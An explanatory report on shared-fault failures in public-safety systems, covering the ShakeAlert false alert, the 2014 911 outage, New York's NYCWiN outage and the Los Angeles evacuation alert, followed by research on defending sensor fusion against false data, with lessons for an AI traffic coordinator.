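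Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at very high reliability, experiments cannot justify assuming that different versions of a program fail independently, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to rely on instead. The subject has come back because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with writing many versions of one program. Versions from one model may well repeat its mistakes, however.

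### An earthquake that never happened

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert sent an earthquake warning to phones across northern California and Nevada after readings from a group of its sensors seemed to agree. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs ShakeAlert for California, Oregon and Washington. An earthquake sends out a fast, weak wave followed by a slower, stronger one. ShakeAlert's stations detect the first, and software tries to warn people before the second arrives.

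*ShakeAlert Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step process. Software processes the incoming data, estimates the earthquake's position and magnitude, combines the estimates to predict the shaking, and issues a message if the prediction passes set thresholds. The system both combines the data and has the authority to act on the result, and it is tightly coupled. People need between 5 and 15 seconds to drop to the floor and take cover, and sending the data and the alert typically takes about 5 more, so a seismologist has no time to look at the readings first.

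At 8:07 that morning, local time, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake 14 miles east of Carson City, Nevada. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert Message Summary* (2025), an automatic record, lists five stations behind the message and includes a forecast of moderate shaking in Carson City after about seven seconds and light shaking in Reno after about 12. Because the magnitude was above 5.0, the warning went out as a Wireless Emergency Alert, the loud phone alert also used in the United States for child abductions. The MyShake app and phone operating systems delivered it as well. People in the San Francisco Bay Area, some 180 miles away, received instructions on their phones to drop, cover and hold on, according to a Reuters report in the AI Incident Database.

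The alert was for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that did not happen. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025, New York Times) reported that USGS took the earthquake off its website moments later. The formal cancellation came about an hour after the alert, according to FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen*.

Five members of Congress, Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues (2025), wrote to USGS to ask why multiple stations would report shaking when there was none. USGS published its preliminary findings in January in *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). Malfunctioning communications between Reno and the data processing centres had produced false readings from three of the five stations. The fourth had a faulty seismometer. The fifth, in a built-up area, had picked up local noise,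 which is common at such stations but rarely strong enough to matter.

The five readings on 4 December therefore had three causes: a single fault produced three of them, and the other two arose separately. EPIC, the ShakeAlert program that detects an earthquake from its first waves, needs a second of data from one station and half a second from three others, according to Lux and Henson (2024), in *Implementation of a Machine Learning Classifier*. Requiring four stations protects well against independent faults. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each station has a one in 1,000 chance of giving a false reading at any moment. The chance that four given stations would all do so at once is one in a trillion. But if a single fault has already produced three false readings, only one more is needed. With 50 other stations in the region, the chance that at least one of them gives a false reading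 is about one in 20. The real chance is lower, because the readings must also fit a single earthquake in time and place.

### The safeguards that failed

ShakeAlert had software to catch bad signals of this kind, but USGS concluded that these controls "proved insufficient". It did not name them. Angie Lux, a scientist at the Berkeley Seismology Lab, which helps to run ShakeAlert, told Graff that the system should have discarded the bad data. Lux and Henson had described a version of EPIC with a machine-learning filter for false triggers, which had run in real time since April 2023, but it isn't clear whether that filter was part of the system that sent the alert.

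The shared fault also defeated the other safeguard, the requirement that several stations agree. If the software had counted stations on one communications link as a single source, the five stations would have counted as three, fewer than the four EPIC requires. But this check would delay the warning of a real earthquake if all the nearest stations sent their data through one link, because the software would have to wait for a more distant station.

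ShakeAlert also uses different methods, which McGuire and colleagues count as a form of redundancy. EPIC uses the first few seconds of the initial wave, a second program called FinDer uses the strongest shaking so far, and a third uses satellite positioning to measure how far the ground has shifted. But EPIC and FinDer both depend on data from seismic stations, so a bad feed can affect both. The satellite program takes the earthquake's position from the other two and estimates only its magnitude, so it can't independently check whether an earthquake has happened.

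The designers had reasons not to make the system more cautious. Before public alerts began in 2019, they had focused on small and moderate earthquakes and cut false alerts to a very low rate. In July 2019, earthquakes of magnitude 6.4 and 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest in southern California. In the larger one, none of the recorded sites with the most severe shaking could have received a useful warning, even with instant delivery. Data links had failed, but the software also gave so much weight to EPIC's early estimate that the combined figure could not have reached 7.1 even if the links had worked perfectly. The developers then spent years making the system faster and better at tracking large earthquakes.

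McGuire and colleagues found that ShakeAlert could raise its alert threshold to about magnitude 5.5 without harming its performance in large earthquakes. That would spare people some unnecessary alerts, but a false detection of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake would still have exceeded the threshold.

The December 2025 alert was ShakeAlert's first "through and through" false alert, Robert de Groot of USGS told KQED, although the system had sometimes exaggerated an earthquake or alerted too many people. About 30 per cent of California's stations need maintenance in an average month, for anything from a software update to a severed cable, according to Cal OES. In six years, none of these separate faults had led to an alert for an earthquake that did not exist, and the first such alert involved a shared fault. A single event is too little to estimate β from, but it fits the model's prediction that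 shared faults will cause most false alarms in a network with a strict agreement rule.

### What has changed since

Soon after the false alert, operators temporarily disconnected some of the Nevada stations. Graff also reported a preliminary finding by Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, that a faulty power system at one station had contributed. Lux linked that station to the data transmission problems. USGS did not mention the power fault in January, so it is still unclear how the fault relates to the communications failure.

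In the same January account, USGS promised to change how its software recognises and processes false triggers, without slowing detection. It gave no date and does not appear to have announced a finished change since. In March 2026, another alert for an earthquake that hadn't happened went out in Northern California, according to SFist's *Another technical glitch caused false earthquake alerts to go out* (2026). USGS describes such errors in its automatic detection as rare and attributes them to signal interference or processing faults.

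Cal OES does not mention the December alert in its August 2026 plan, but the plan covers the kind of weakness involved. The state is connecting many of its stations to a public-safety microwave network, which gives their data a second route to the processing centres, so one broken link is less likely to affect many stations. However, this applies to California's stations, and the fault was in communications from Reno.

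Nevada may get many more stations. The state's seismological laboratory and USGS are planning to extend ShakeAlert there, and will ask Congress for money to build it in the 2028 fiscal year, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Earthquake early warning system coming to Nevada* (2026). Stations closer to an earthquake would detect it sooner. But if the new stations also send their data through a single link from Reno, a malfunction in that link could produce false readings from far more than three stations at once.

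## What happened when a shared public-safety system failed?

Many American public-safety services already depend on a shared part, as Nevada's earthquake stations may come to depend on one link from Reno. Official inquiries have traced three failures of such shared parts: a 911 routing centre in Colorado in 2014, New York City's wireless network in 2019 and Los Angeles County's phone alerts in 2025. All three began with a technical fault rather than an intrusion, and none of the systems had an AI coordinator.

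### Six hours without 911

When someone dials 911, the phone network has to send the call to the right one of about 6,000 call centres in the United States. Washington State once did this with about ten special switches inside the state. In 2009 it began moving to a newer design, in which a gateway in Seattle or Spokane turned each call into internet data and sent it to a router in Englewood, Colorado, or to a second one in Miami. The router looked up the caller's location, chose the call centre and sent the call back to Washington. Intrado, which ran both routers, could move Englewood's calls to Miami if Englewood failed. The FCC's *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014), an inquiry by the American telecoms regulator, describes this design and the night it failed.

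Some call centres still received their calls over an older type of phone line. For these, a program in Englewood assigned each call to a line and numbered each assignment in a log. Intrado's programmers had set a maximum for that number. At 11:54 p.m. Pacific time on 9 April 2014, the log reached the maximum and the program stopped assigning lines. The router kept accepting calls and requesting lines for them, but the requests timed out and the calls failed. Many callers heard a busy signal.

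The fault cut off 81 call centres in seven states, in areas with more than 11 million people. Washington had 52 of them, spread across all 39 of its counties. More than 6,600 calls failed, although early reports had put the number at about 4,300. Mobile calls were the most likely to fail. In Washington, Minnesota and North Carolina, only 43 of 3,598 got through, compared with 709 of 2,347 landline calls. The FCC (2015) later listed a heart attack, an overdose and a break-in among the emergencies for which callers had reportedly sought help. Nobody appears to have died as a result of the fault.

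Call centres with newer, internet-based lines kept receiving calls through the same router in Englewood. A few calls to the other centres also got through, most likely through Miami. In northern California, the fault blocked only calls from customers of two mobile companies. As in the Optus outage, the call centres did not notice the missing calls. Their officials learned of the outage when FCC staff contacted them during the investigation.

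A call centre that loses service can usually have its calls sent to a neighbouring centre. That night the neighbouring centres were generally on the same Englewood router, so they had lost service too.

### Why the calls did not go to Miami

Intrado's staff moved the calls to Miami by hand at about 6 a.m., and service returned almost at once. If they had done so when the first alarms went off, the outage would have lasted about one hour instead of six.

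The equipment should have switched routers automatically. The gateways in Seattle and Spokane could send a call to the other router if the first one failed. But the Englewood router was still running, and it didn't signal the gateways when a call failed inside it, so they kept sending it more calls. The FCC called this a "silent failure".

The switch therefore depended on people, and the alarms gave them little reason to act. The first came at 12:54 a.m., an hour after the log had filled up. The monitoring software graded these alarms "low level", a default setting that Intrado's system administrator had accepted. It produced several thousand of them for calls that had not gone through, but it grouped them in a summary. Staff therefore saw a minor entry on a list instead of the number of alarms, which was the best sign of how serious the fault was.

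CenturyLink, the phone company that held Washington's 911 contract and used Intrado as a subcontractor, had a separate 911 failure in three Oregon counties that night, caused by a maintenance problem. For several hours, engineers at both companies believed the two outages were connected, which was reasonable because the states are neighbours and CenturyLink served both. They were looking for one cause behind two unrelated faults, the opposite of the mistake ShakeAlert's software made when it counted one fault as several independent readings.

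Accounts differ on when Intrado learned of the failure. CenturyLink said its repair centre notified Intrado at 12:58. According to Intrado's timeline, it understood the scale of the problem at around 2:00, when CenturyLink told it that call centres across Washington were down. Even counting from the later time, four hours passed before the switch.

Another company, TCS, found the problem with a simple count. It provided 911 routing instructions for Comcast's internet phone customers in a small part of Washington. When a call centre receives a call from one of these customers, its equipment normally requests the caller's address from TCS. That morning TCS received far fewer address requests than calls had gone out, and the mismatch set off an alarm. At 2:45 a.m. TCS phoned Comcast, and the two companies sent Comcast's callers to an emergency call centre that TCS ran. TCS couldn't see inside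 Intrado's equipment, but it could detect the failure because it measured whether calls were arriving. After the outage, Intrado added an alarm based on the share of calls completed.

Communication between the companies and the call centres was also poor. Washington's call centres had contracts with CenturyLink but not with Intrado, and officials in several counties told the FCC that they had waited on hold with CenturyLink for half an hour. CenturyLink sent mass emails at about 3 a.m., many of them to wrong addresses, according to Snohomish County. CenturyLink said it was phoning call centres while also handling a large number of incoming calls. Intrado later told the FCC that its contracts prevented it from compiling a full account of the outage for others.

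The FCC blamed a preventable software error for starting the outage, and the alarms and poor communication for prolonging it. It said the outage spread so widely partly because the system's design put critical functions for many states in two places. That design had lowered costs and also had a safety advantage, since calls can move to a distant site when a local one fails. After a severe windstorm in 2012, the FCC had concluded that newer systems of this general type would probably have reduced the damage to emergency communications.

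CenturyLink agreed to pay a fine of $16 million, Verizon $3.4 million and Intrado $1.4 million. Intrado, whose software had failed, paid the least because the FCC scaled the fines to the number of affected call centres each company served. CenturyLink served 63, Verizon 13 and Intrado five, so each company paid roughly $250,000 per centre.

### Eleven days without New York's network

New York planned its municipal wireless network, NYCWiN, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to give the police, the fire department and other agencies their own fast data links. Its builders had prepared for many kinds of failure. In 2008 the city's technology commissioner said the network had 400 radio sites, two interchangeable operations centres, backup generators and several separate fibre lines. Gartner, a consultancy the city hired to assess the network, recorded no network-wide interruption between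 2009, when it became fully operational, and April 2019.

Each radio site had a GPS receiver because neighbouring sites need very closely synchronised clocks to hand a moving device from one to the next. Just before 8 p.m. New York time on 6 April 2019, the GPS week counter, which would later disrupt Telstra's clocks, returned to zero. The date was known in advance, and the US Department of Homeland Security had written to operators a year earlier, urging them to contact their receivers' makers and install the latest firmware (the software built into a device). A suitable update existed, but Northrop Grumman, the contractor that ran the network, would have had to visit the sites to install it. Gartner found that nobody had presented this option to the city.

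When the counter reset, alerts at the operations centre showed that sites had lost their lock on the satellites. The sites kept running on their stored position and time, but as that data expired they fell out of sync with each other and dropped out one by one during the night. The stored time was a local default that lasted only hours, while the repair took until 17 April. Northrop Grumman waited almost three hours before it told the city's technology department, according to StateScoop's *NYC mayor's report blames IT department for 11-day wireless outage*. Another two days passed before the department set up a way for agencies to report what they had lost.

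The generators, the spare fibre and the second operations centre made no difference, because every site had a receiver with the same outdated firmware, and all the receivers reached the same date at the same moment. In the beta-factor model, this fault counts entirely toward the shared fraction.

About ten agencies lost connections. Some 200 traffic cameras stopped sending images, air and water monitors could not transmit their readings, and building inspectors could not reach their database from the field, StateScoop reported. The Associated Press (2019) reported that 40 police licence-plate readers and the wireless readers for water meters were also affected. Government Technology's *Audit of NYC Wireless Network Crash Outlines Causes Fixes* nevertheless quotes City Hall as saying there had been "no interruptions to city services". That is hard to reconcile with the agencies' losses, unless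 "services" means only what residents would notice.

### What the traffic lights did

The city's transport department also lost remote control of more than 12,000 traffic signal controllers, but the lights kept operating as usual, according to City & State's *DOT takes on city's wireless shutdown* (2019). The Associated Press's report that the fault had "disrupted" traffic lights at 13,000 junctions referred to this lost connection. The controllers had a backup to the network's clock, but an official warned that if they stayed disconnected for too long, their clocks could drift and the lights could fall out of step. Cordell Schachter, the department's chief technology officer, called this a theoretical risk. "We haven't seen any impact yet," he said, adding that inspectors were driving around the city to check.

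Schachter had an interest in reassuring people and was speaking on the fifth day of an 11-day outage. Still, inspectors on the street could check the lights while the data link was down, and the explanation makes technical sense. A controller clock that drifts by a second a day, as in the Port Alder example, would be 11 seconds off by the end of the outage. That is enough to disrupt a run of green lights along an avenue, but it would not make any junction show green in conflicting directions.

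The city could no longer see or adjust its traffic signals from the centre, but drivers probably saw little difference because the lights could still work on their own. New York's cameras had no such fallback, since a camera that can't send pictures is useless to a control room.

The failure would have affected more agencies a few years earlier, before the city began closing the network. At its peak in the early 2010s, the network served 29 agencies and about 800,000 devices. The city decided to close it because it cost about $40 million a year, and in January 2016 asked agencies to leave by June 2019. By the time of the failure, the police, the fire department and the environmental agency had begun moving critical systems to commercial networks. Gartner listed the slow closure among the causes of the failure, because technology near the end of its life tends to receive less attention.

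### A warning without a map

On 9 January 2025, while several wildfires were burning in Los Angeles County, emergency staff prepared an evacuation warning for San Fernando Valley residents near the Kenneth Fire. At 3:56 p.m. the warning instead went to phones across the whole county, which has nearly ten million residents.

An alert like this passes through several organisations. Commanders at the fire decide which areas to warn, and staff at the county's emergency centre write the message in software from the company Genasys, picking the area from a map of evacuation zones drawn in advance. The software sends the text and the area's boundary to a federal system, IPAWS, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2025) describes as an internet-based network that acts as a gateway for official alerts. Phone companies then deliver the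 message. On 9 January the text reached IPAWS without the boundary, so the warning went to the entire county.

Staff cancelled the warning after 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction 20 minutes later, according to the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025). The original warning had made matters worse because it was vague about the location and had no time stamp. If it had clearly named the area, people 40 miles away could have worked out that it was not for them.

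### Three explanations

County staff entered the target area correctly, and nobody involved disputes this. The congressional inquiry led by Garcia, a Democrat from Long Beach, found the same (Insurance Journal, 2025). Those involved disagree about what happened to the boundary afterwards.

Genasys attributes the failure to a local network disruption, not to software. It says the disruption interfered with the transfer of data to IPAWS, so the target area failed to register in that channel but was correct in all the others. The company says the fires had put networks under exceptional strain.

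Los Angeles County (2025) told Garcia in a letter that staff saw nothing unusual on their screens while they drafted and sent the message. The error became obvious only when the public received it. Genasys had told the county that it had traced the problem to the second version of its user interface but could not reproduce it.

Garcia's office called it a software failure. The office accepted that a network disruption might have kept the boundary from reaching IPAWS, as Genasys believed, but also found that the software had not warned staff that the boundary was missing and that the alert would go to everyone.

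Much of this dispute is about which part to call the cause. A network disruption may well have removed the boundary, but the software then let the warning go out without one. The company's own repair is evidence for Garcia's side. Within 48 hours, Genasys added a check that detects an alert with no target area and tells the user that it will go to the whole county, according to CBS News' *Company behind incorrect evacuation alert in Los Angeles* (2025). With that check in place on 9 January, the lost boundary would probably have triggered a message to the user instead of an alert to millions of phones.

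The network disruption is still a supposition because nobody has reproduced the error. It is also unclear how a network disruption relates to the user interface that Genasys blamed earlier.

Los Angeles County's alert software was also fairly new. An after-action review for the county found a "clear gap" in the transition from the previous system, but the gap did not appear to have caused significant problems during the fires.

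### The repeat alerts

Phones in Los Angeles kept receiving evacuation messages later that day and over the following days, even though both the Genasys software and independent trackers showed no active alert. The county concluded that a separate fault in the phone networks caused these "echoes". The strongest evidence was that some of them were messages from other alerting authorities, which had nothing to do with the county's software.

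In January, county officials suspected that fire damage to phone towers had caused the echoes. By April, the county was telling Garcia that equipment had probably stored the messages when it lost power and sent them out when the power came back. In May, Garcia's office rejected the idea that downed towers were responsible and blamed overloaded networks, alerts set to stay active for a long time and the lack of a unique identifier on each message. Presumably, a phone that can't match a message to one it has already shown will treat it as new.

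The distinction between the two faults hardly mattered to people in the county, who had received one false warning and were now seeing more on their phones. The county lost the use of its own channel from 10 to 30 January because of an alert that was in effect for less than three minutes. During that time, the state's emergency services office sent the county's phone alerts on its own system, while county staff chose the wording and the area.

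The system that failed had also made evacuation warnings much faster. Genasys says that in earlier wildfires it took an average of 40 to 60 minutes to issue a warning after first responders asked for one, compared with six minutes using its platform in January. It also says this likely saved hundreds of lives, but offers no evidence. The county supports the general point, describing its earlier method as slow and prone to error. Before it had ready-made zones, staff drew each area on a map by hand and moved files between several systems.

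### The three failures compared

| | 911 routing, 2014 | New York wireless network, 2019 | Los Angeles alert, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | A log reached its preset maximum | GPS receivers lacked an update for a date reset | A warning lost its map boundary |
| Path | One router stopped passing calls to centres in seven states | Radio sites lost exact time, then dropped out, and their devices lost contact | County software to federal gateway to phones |
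| Reach | 81 call centres, over 11 million people, over 6,600 failed calls | About ten agencies | Nearly ten million people |
| Duration | About six hours | 11 days | Under three minutes to cancel, with repeat alerts for days |
| What kept working | Call centres on newer lines, the Miami router | Traffic lights on their own timing, systems already moved to commercial networks | Other alert channels, the state's alert system |
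| What ended it | Staff moved calls to Miami by hand | Repairs to the network | Staff cancelled the warning and sent a correction |

The 911 outage and the Los Angeles warning affected similar numbers of people. A needless warning mostly causes alarm and a loss of trust, but a failed 911 call may leave someone who is having a heart attack without an ambulance.

The failures also lasted as long as they did for different reasons. In Colorado, the six hours went to finding the fault, and fixing it took almost no time. New York's operators had alerts on the first evening, but restoring the network took 11 days. Los Angeles found and fixed its problem quickly, but that hardly helped because a public warning takes effect as soon as people read it. A city that shortens only one of these delays may gain little if another is longer.

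All three systems had backups. The Miami backup worked because the fault had not reached it, though it may have been closer to failure than it looked. Intrado later raised the log's maximum in both places, which suggests that Miami's program had a similar limit but had used up fewer numbers. New York's radio sites could not fail at different times because they all used the same calendar.

Much depended on what each system did when something it needed was missing. The Englewood router dropped the call, New York's traffic lights continued on their own timing, and the Los Angeles warning went to everybody. Sending a warning too widely is defensible because it still reaches the people in danger, which a blocked warning would not. But even if the designers chose that behaviour for this reason, the person sending the warning needed to know about it.

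Two of the failures were also predictable almost to the day. Anyone checking Intrado's log could have seen it filling up, which is why the company now checks it weekly, and the GPS date had been fixed since the counting began in 1980. In both cases, the people who could have acted either did not have this information or did not see acting on it as their job.

### What carries over to an AI coordinator

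None of these systems combined several feeds into an estimate of what was happening or chose a response. The three cases therefore provide no evidence about how often an AI coordinator would misread a crash, or how it would behave when its feeds disagree. The closest to automated judgement was in Los Angeles, where a Genasys algorithm draws the evacuation zones based on population density, hazards and escape routes. No inquiry blamed the zones. CBS News reported that Kevin McGowan, the county's emergency director, said alerts go out automatically, with nobody at a desk sending them. But the county's letter to Garcia, which is more detailed, describes staff drafting and sending each message, so the automation was probably limited to the steps after that.

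An AI coordinator would need a data network, accurate time and a channel to the public, and would probably use the city's existing ones. A coordinator running on New York's NYCWiN network in April 2019 would have lost 200 traffic cameras and 40 plate readers overnight, along with its means of adjusting more than 12,000 signals. The lights would presumably have kept working if the city had preserved their independent timing when it installed the coordinator. If the city had removed that timing to save money, the lights could have failed too.

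The cases also don't show how often such failures happen, because inquiries follow large failures and not the times a backup router takes over unnoticed. New York's network had run for about ten years before its first general failure, and Los Angeles County issued dozens of other phone alerts during the January fires without incident.

It is unclear whether a coordinator would have shortened the 911 outage. It could compare calls sent with calls received, as TCS did, but for every company at once, and raise an alarm within minutes. It could also repeat the engineers' mistake about Oregon, because software that looks for a single explanation of simultaneous reports may treat two unrelated outages as one. Intrado's staff eventually ruled Oregon out, but a coordinator with the authority to reroute calls might have acted on the wrong diagnosis before anyone could correct it.

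## What happens when someone feeds false data to a system that combines sensors?

A coordinator that combines several feeds has some protection against deception, because a false reading should disagree with the true ones. If one detector on Harbour Bridge in Port Alder falsely reports a queue, the camera still shows moving traffic and the detectors at each end still count cars crossing. To make the coordinator believe in the queue, someone would have to falsify all these feeds at once and make them match. (Comparison works best for measurements. It is harder to check text that a language model reads.)

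Deliberate interference is harder to plan for than accidental faults, even shared ones, because engineers can estimate how often a detector sticks but not when or where someone will choose to interfere. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) therefore assumed nothing about the size or pattern of false readings, only about how many sensors produce them.

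### When one sensor counts for most

*Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on physical signals that sensors respond to but were not designed to detect. Papers that report deceiving sensors with these signals commonly recommend cross-checking several sensors as a defence. This assumes that enough of the sensors still give true readings, which is often reasonable because deceiving several at once is difficult, even when they are of the same kind. But in a few studies, researchers falsified the combined estimate through one sensor, because the software that combined the readings relied mainly on that sensor.

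Ordinary good practice leads systems to rely heavily on one sensor. Suppose a camera's estimate of the queue on Harbour Bridge is typically off by 3 cars and the road detectors' estimate by 1. If their errors are independent, the most accurate combination weights each estimate by one over the square of its typical error, which gives the camera 10 per cent of the weight and the detectors 90 per cent. False data that shifts the camera's estimate by 20 cars then moves the combined estimate by only 2. The same shift in the detectors' estimate moves it by 18, because the camera has too little weight to correct much of the error.

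Taking the middle value of several readings is less accurate than averaging them in normal use, but it is harder to distort. If three feeds report a queue of 12, 13 and 33 cars, the average is about 19 and the middle value is 13.

*How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reviews 121 papers on self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that combining data from several sensors, known as fusion, makes it much harder to deceive a vehicle through a single sensor, because an object missing from one sensor's data may still appear in another's. They also warned that fusion is "not a certified method", and that attackers who plan for it can still bias the result. Other researchers have proved guarantees for particular fusion models, but fusion in general has none.

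There is little evidence on whether combining sensors protects a system from false data. Zhang and colleagues counted 59 published ways to deceive a vehicle's object detection or positioning, and researchers had tested only four of them against a system that fuses sensors. Many of the other 55 might fail against fusion, but the lack of testing also means that fusion has faced few serious attempts to defeat it. Laboratory results can also overstate the danger to a complete vehicle, because researchers often link a few AI models together and treat them as the whole system. Real driving software has further steps that absorb errors. One open-source system, for example, smooths each object's path before predicting where it will go next.

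Fusion can also perform poorly when a sensor is merely broken. *MSC-Bench* (2025) tests driving software under 16 kinds of corruption, which cover bad weather and sensor failures but not deception. It notes that systems with several sensors have problems that a single sensor does not, such as readings that are out of step with each other. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) studies software that draws road maps from cameras and laser scanners. Many such programs assume every sensor is present and do poorly when one is missing or corrupted. Several remedies, including training with one sensor's data sometimes removed, gave uneven results on their own but a large improvement when combined.

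### From vehicles to cities

A car's sensors overlap far more than a city's do. The camera and laser scanner on a car view the same road at the same moment, while two traffic cameras may cover different streets. Even a city with thousands of sensors may have only two or three that can check a given reading.

Distance gives a city some protection, because a person beside one junction cannot physically interfere with sensors across town. But all the readings travel to the coordinator over a network, and distance does not protect against false data that enters there. Zhang and colleagues left attacks on vehicle networks out of their survey, so it offers little evidence about this risk.

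I expect the general lesson to apply to traffic centres as well as cars, since weighting feeds by accuracy works the same way in both, but the success rates will not carry over.

### How many false sensors are too many?

Suppose four detectors measure the speed of traffic on one road. Two report 30 km/h and two report 60. No software can tell from these readings which pair is false, because they would be the same either way. With five detectors, two of them false, only the true speed would be reported by three.

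Fawzi and colleagues extended this reasoning to systems that change over time, in which sensors measure different but related quantities. They compared pairs of situations that a system might be in, and counted the sensors whose readings would differ between the two at some point during the observation period. Software can always recover the true situation only if, for every pair, this count is more than twice the number of false sensors. Exactly twice is not enough, as in the four-detector example. With p sensors in total, the best possible system therefore tolerates the largest whole number of false sensors below p/2, which is one out of three or four, two out of five and four out of ten.

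The total number of sensors can be misleading, however. If Port Alder has 200 detectors but only three would read differently when Harbour Bridge is blocked, the coordinator can tolerate only one false detector when judging whether the bridge is blocked. Watching for longer may help, because a blockage eventually changes the readings of detectors further away.

Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost all systems of the kind they studied reach the best possible figure. "Almost all" means that if someone picked the numbers that describe the system at random, the probability of getting an exception would be zero. A city may be one of the exceptions, because most of its streets have no effect on most of its sensors, and a system with many such gaps can fall well short of the best figure.

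The proof assumes that the system is linear, which means that effects add up in proportion to their causes, and that its designers know exactly how it behaves. It also assumes that the same sensors stay false throughout and that the true readings contain no random error. Traffic meets none of these conditions well. For example, the size of a jam is not proportional to the number of cars that caused it. The one-half result is therefore most useful as an upper limit, and a city may do a good deal worse.

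Even under those assumptions, the calculations can be impractical. Fawzi and colleagues' direct method of finding how many false sensors a system can tolerate may require checking every possible set of sensors. There are about a million sets for 20 sensors and more than 10³⁰ for 100. Fawzi and colleagues also gave a faster method of recovering the system's true state, but it may tolerate fewer false sensors.

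The limit applies regardless of why a sensor is wrong. In the false earthquake alert of December 2025, all five stations behind the message were wrong by accident, and no method of combining their data could have given the correct result.

### Computers that receive different messages

A city may run its coordinator on several servers so that one can fail without stopping the service. The servers then need to agree with each other, which is hard if one machine can send different messages to different servers. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a problem in which generals surround a city and communicate by messenger, and some of the generals may be traitors.

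Suppose a gateway (a machine that passes on readings) in Port Alder reports to two servers whether Harbour Bridge is open. Server A receives "open" from the gateway, but server B reports to A that it received "blocked". Either the gateway sent two different messages or B is passing on a false one. A cannot distinguish these cases, so it has no safe rule to follow. If A always acts on the gateway's message, B must do the same, and a faulty gateway can then leave one server acting on "open" and the other on "blocked".

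A third server solves the problem. Each server passes the message it received to the other two, then goes with the majority. If the gateway works properly and server C is faulty, A and B each hold at least two copies of the correct message. If the gateway is faulty instead, all three servers work properly and hold the same three messages, so they reach the same decision.

Lamport and colleagues proved that a group needs at least 3m + 1 members, including the one that sends the original message, to cope with m faulty ones. Requiring only approximate agreement does not lower this number. The proof assumes that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that a missing message can be detected. Their method takes nine messages per decision with four members and 156 with seven. The table compares the 3m + 1 limit with the one for sensors.

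| Sensors or computers | False sensors tolerable, at best | Faulty computers tolerable, without signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 |

Servers can agree on a false message, as they will if the gateway sends "blocked" to all of them while traffic is flowing. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommended several separate devices for important inputs, as well as several computers.

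### Checking readings against what is possible

Consistency checks compare a reading with other readings, earlier readings or physical limits. Suppose the detectors at the two ends of Harbour Bridge each count 40 cars a minute, while a detector in the middle reports stationary traffic. Cars could not keep leaving the bridge at that rate if traffic in the middle had stopped, so at least one of the three detectors must be wrong.

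Vehicle researchers use the same idea to check whether an object moves in a physically plausible way or vanishes from one camera frame to the next. Zhang and colleagues judged these checks most effective outdoors, where detailed surroundings give the software plenty to compare.

Researchers have applied similar checks to traffic and pedestrians. *Detecting Switching Attacks On Traffic Flow Regulation For Changing Driving Patterns* (2025) describes how some earlier researchers searched data from vehicles for inconsistencies and others compared road sensors with social data from drivers and passengers. In *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues modelled Melbourne's street network and its pedestrian counters to detect false counts. Their work is closer to a working city than most because they used Melbourne's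 real counts, but they generated the false data themselves.

A coordinator can also check readings against its own actions. If it lengthens a green light, the queue should shrink, and a detector that registers no change is suspect. Xiao and colleagues noted that readings are partly predictable in any system that acts and then measures the result. The same feedback can amplify a false reading, as when a faulty sensor causes a camera stabiliser to shake the camera.

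Checks catch large errors better than small ones. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) warns that classical methods miss false data that stays within normal variation. A check still limits the harm. Suppose five detectors measure the speed on a road, and the coordinator discards any reading more than 10 km/h from the middle one. A single false reading that passes the check can shift the average by only about 2 km/h. The danger is greater where small errors add up. If a car park's software misses one car a minute, its count will be wrong by 60 cars after an hour.

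A stricter check would also discard more true readings. If a coordinator checks 1,000 sensors every minute and rejects one true reading in 10,000, it will discard 144 a day. Some of these may be the most important readings. After a collision, the nearest detector is the first to register stopped traffic, and its readings differ from those of all its neighbours until the queue grows. A city would therefore do better to have the software flag suspicious readings than delete them.

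Researchers who work on routing also disagree about how cautious to be. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* proposes a detector that keeps disruption small under the worst attack. Yu, Thorpe and colleagues (2024) objected in *Sensing Resource Allocation Against Data-Poisoning Attacks in Traffic Routing* that planning for the worst case often makes the response too conservative. They preferred to find out more about which data is false.

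### Where to put trusted sensors

A city with a few trusted sensors, such as drones with limited flying time, has to decide where to use them. Yu, Thorpe and colleagues tested a method on a standard computer model of the road network in Anaheim, California, with 416 junctions and 914 stretches of road. They divided the network into 27 areas by postcode and considered 27 patterns of false data, each exaggerating the traffic in one area.

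The software first worked out the best routes for drivers under each pattern, assuming the planner knew which pattern it faced. It then grouped the patterns that led to nearly the same routes, since telling those apart wouldn't help a planner. Only seven of the 27 areas changed the best routes, and the patterns fell into five groups. Next, the software chose areas to check so that the trusted readings would distinguish the groups as clearly as possible, giving priority to the pair that was hardest to separate. Finally, it compared the trusted readings with the reported ones, estimated how likely each pattern was, and chose routes accordingly.

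Checking five of the 27 areas brought the cost of travel close to the best possible. Checking areas at random could result in a much higher cost, depending on the pattern.

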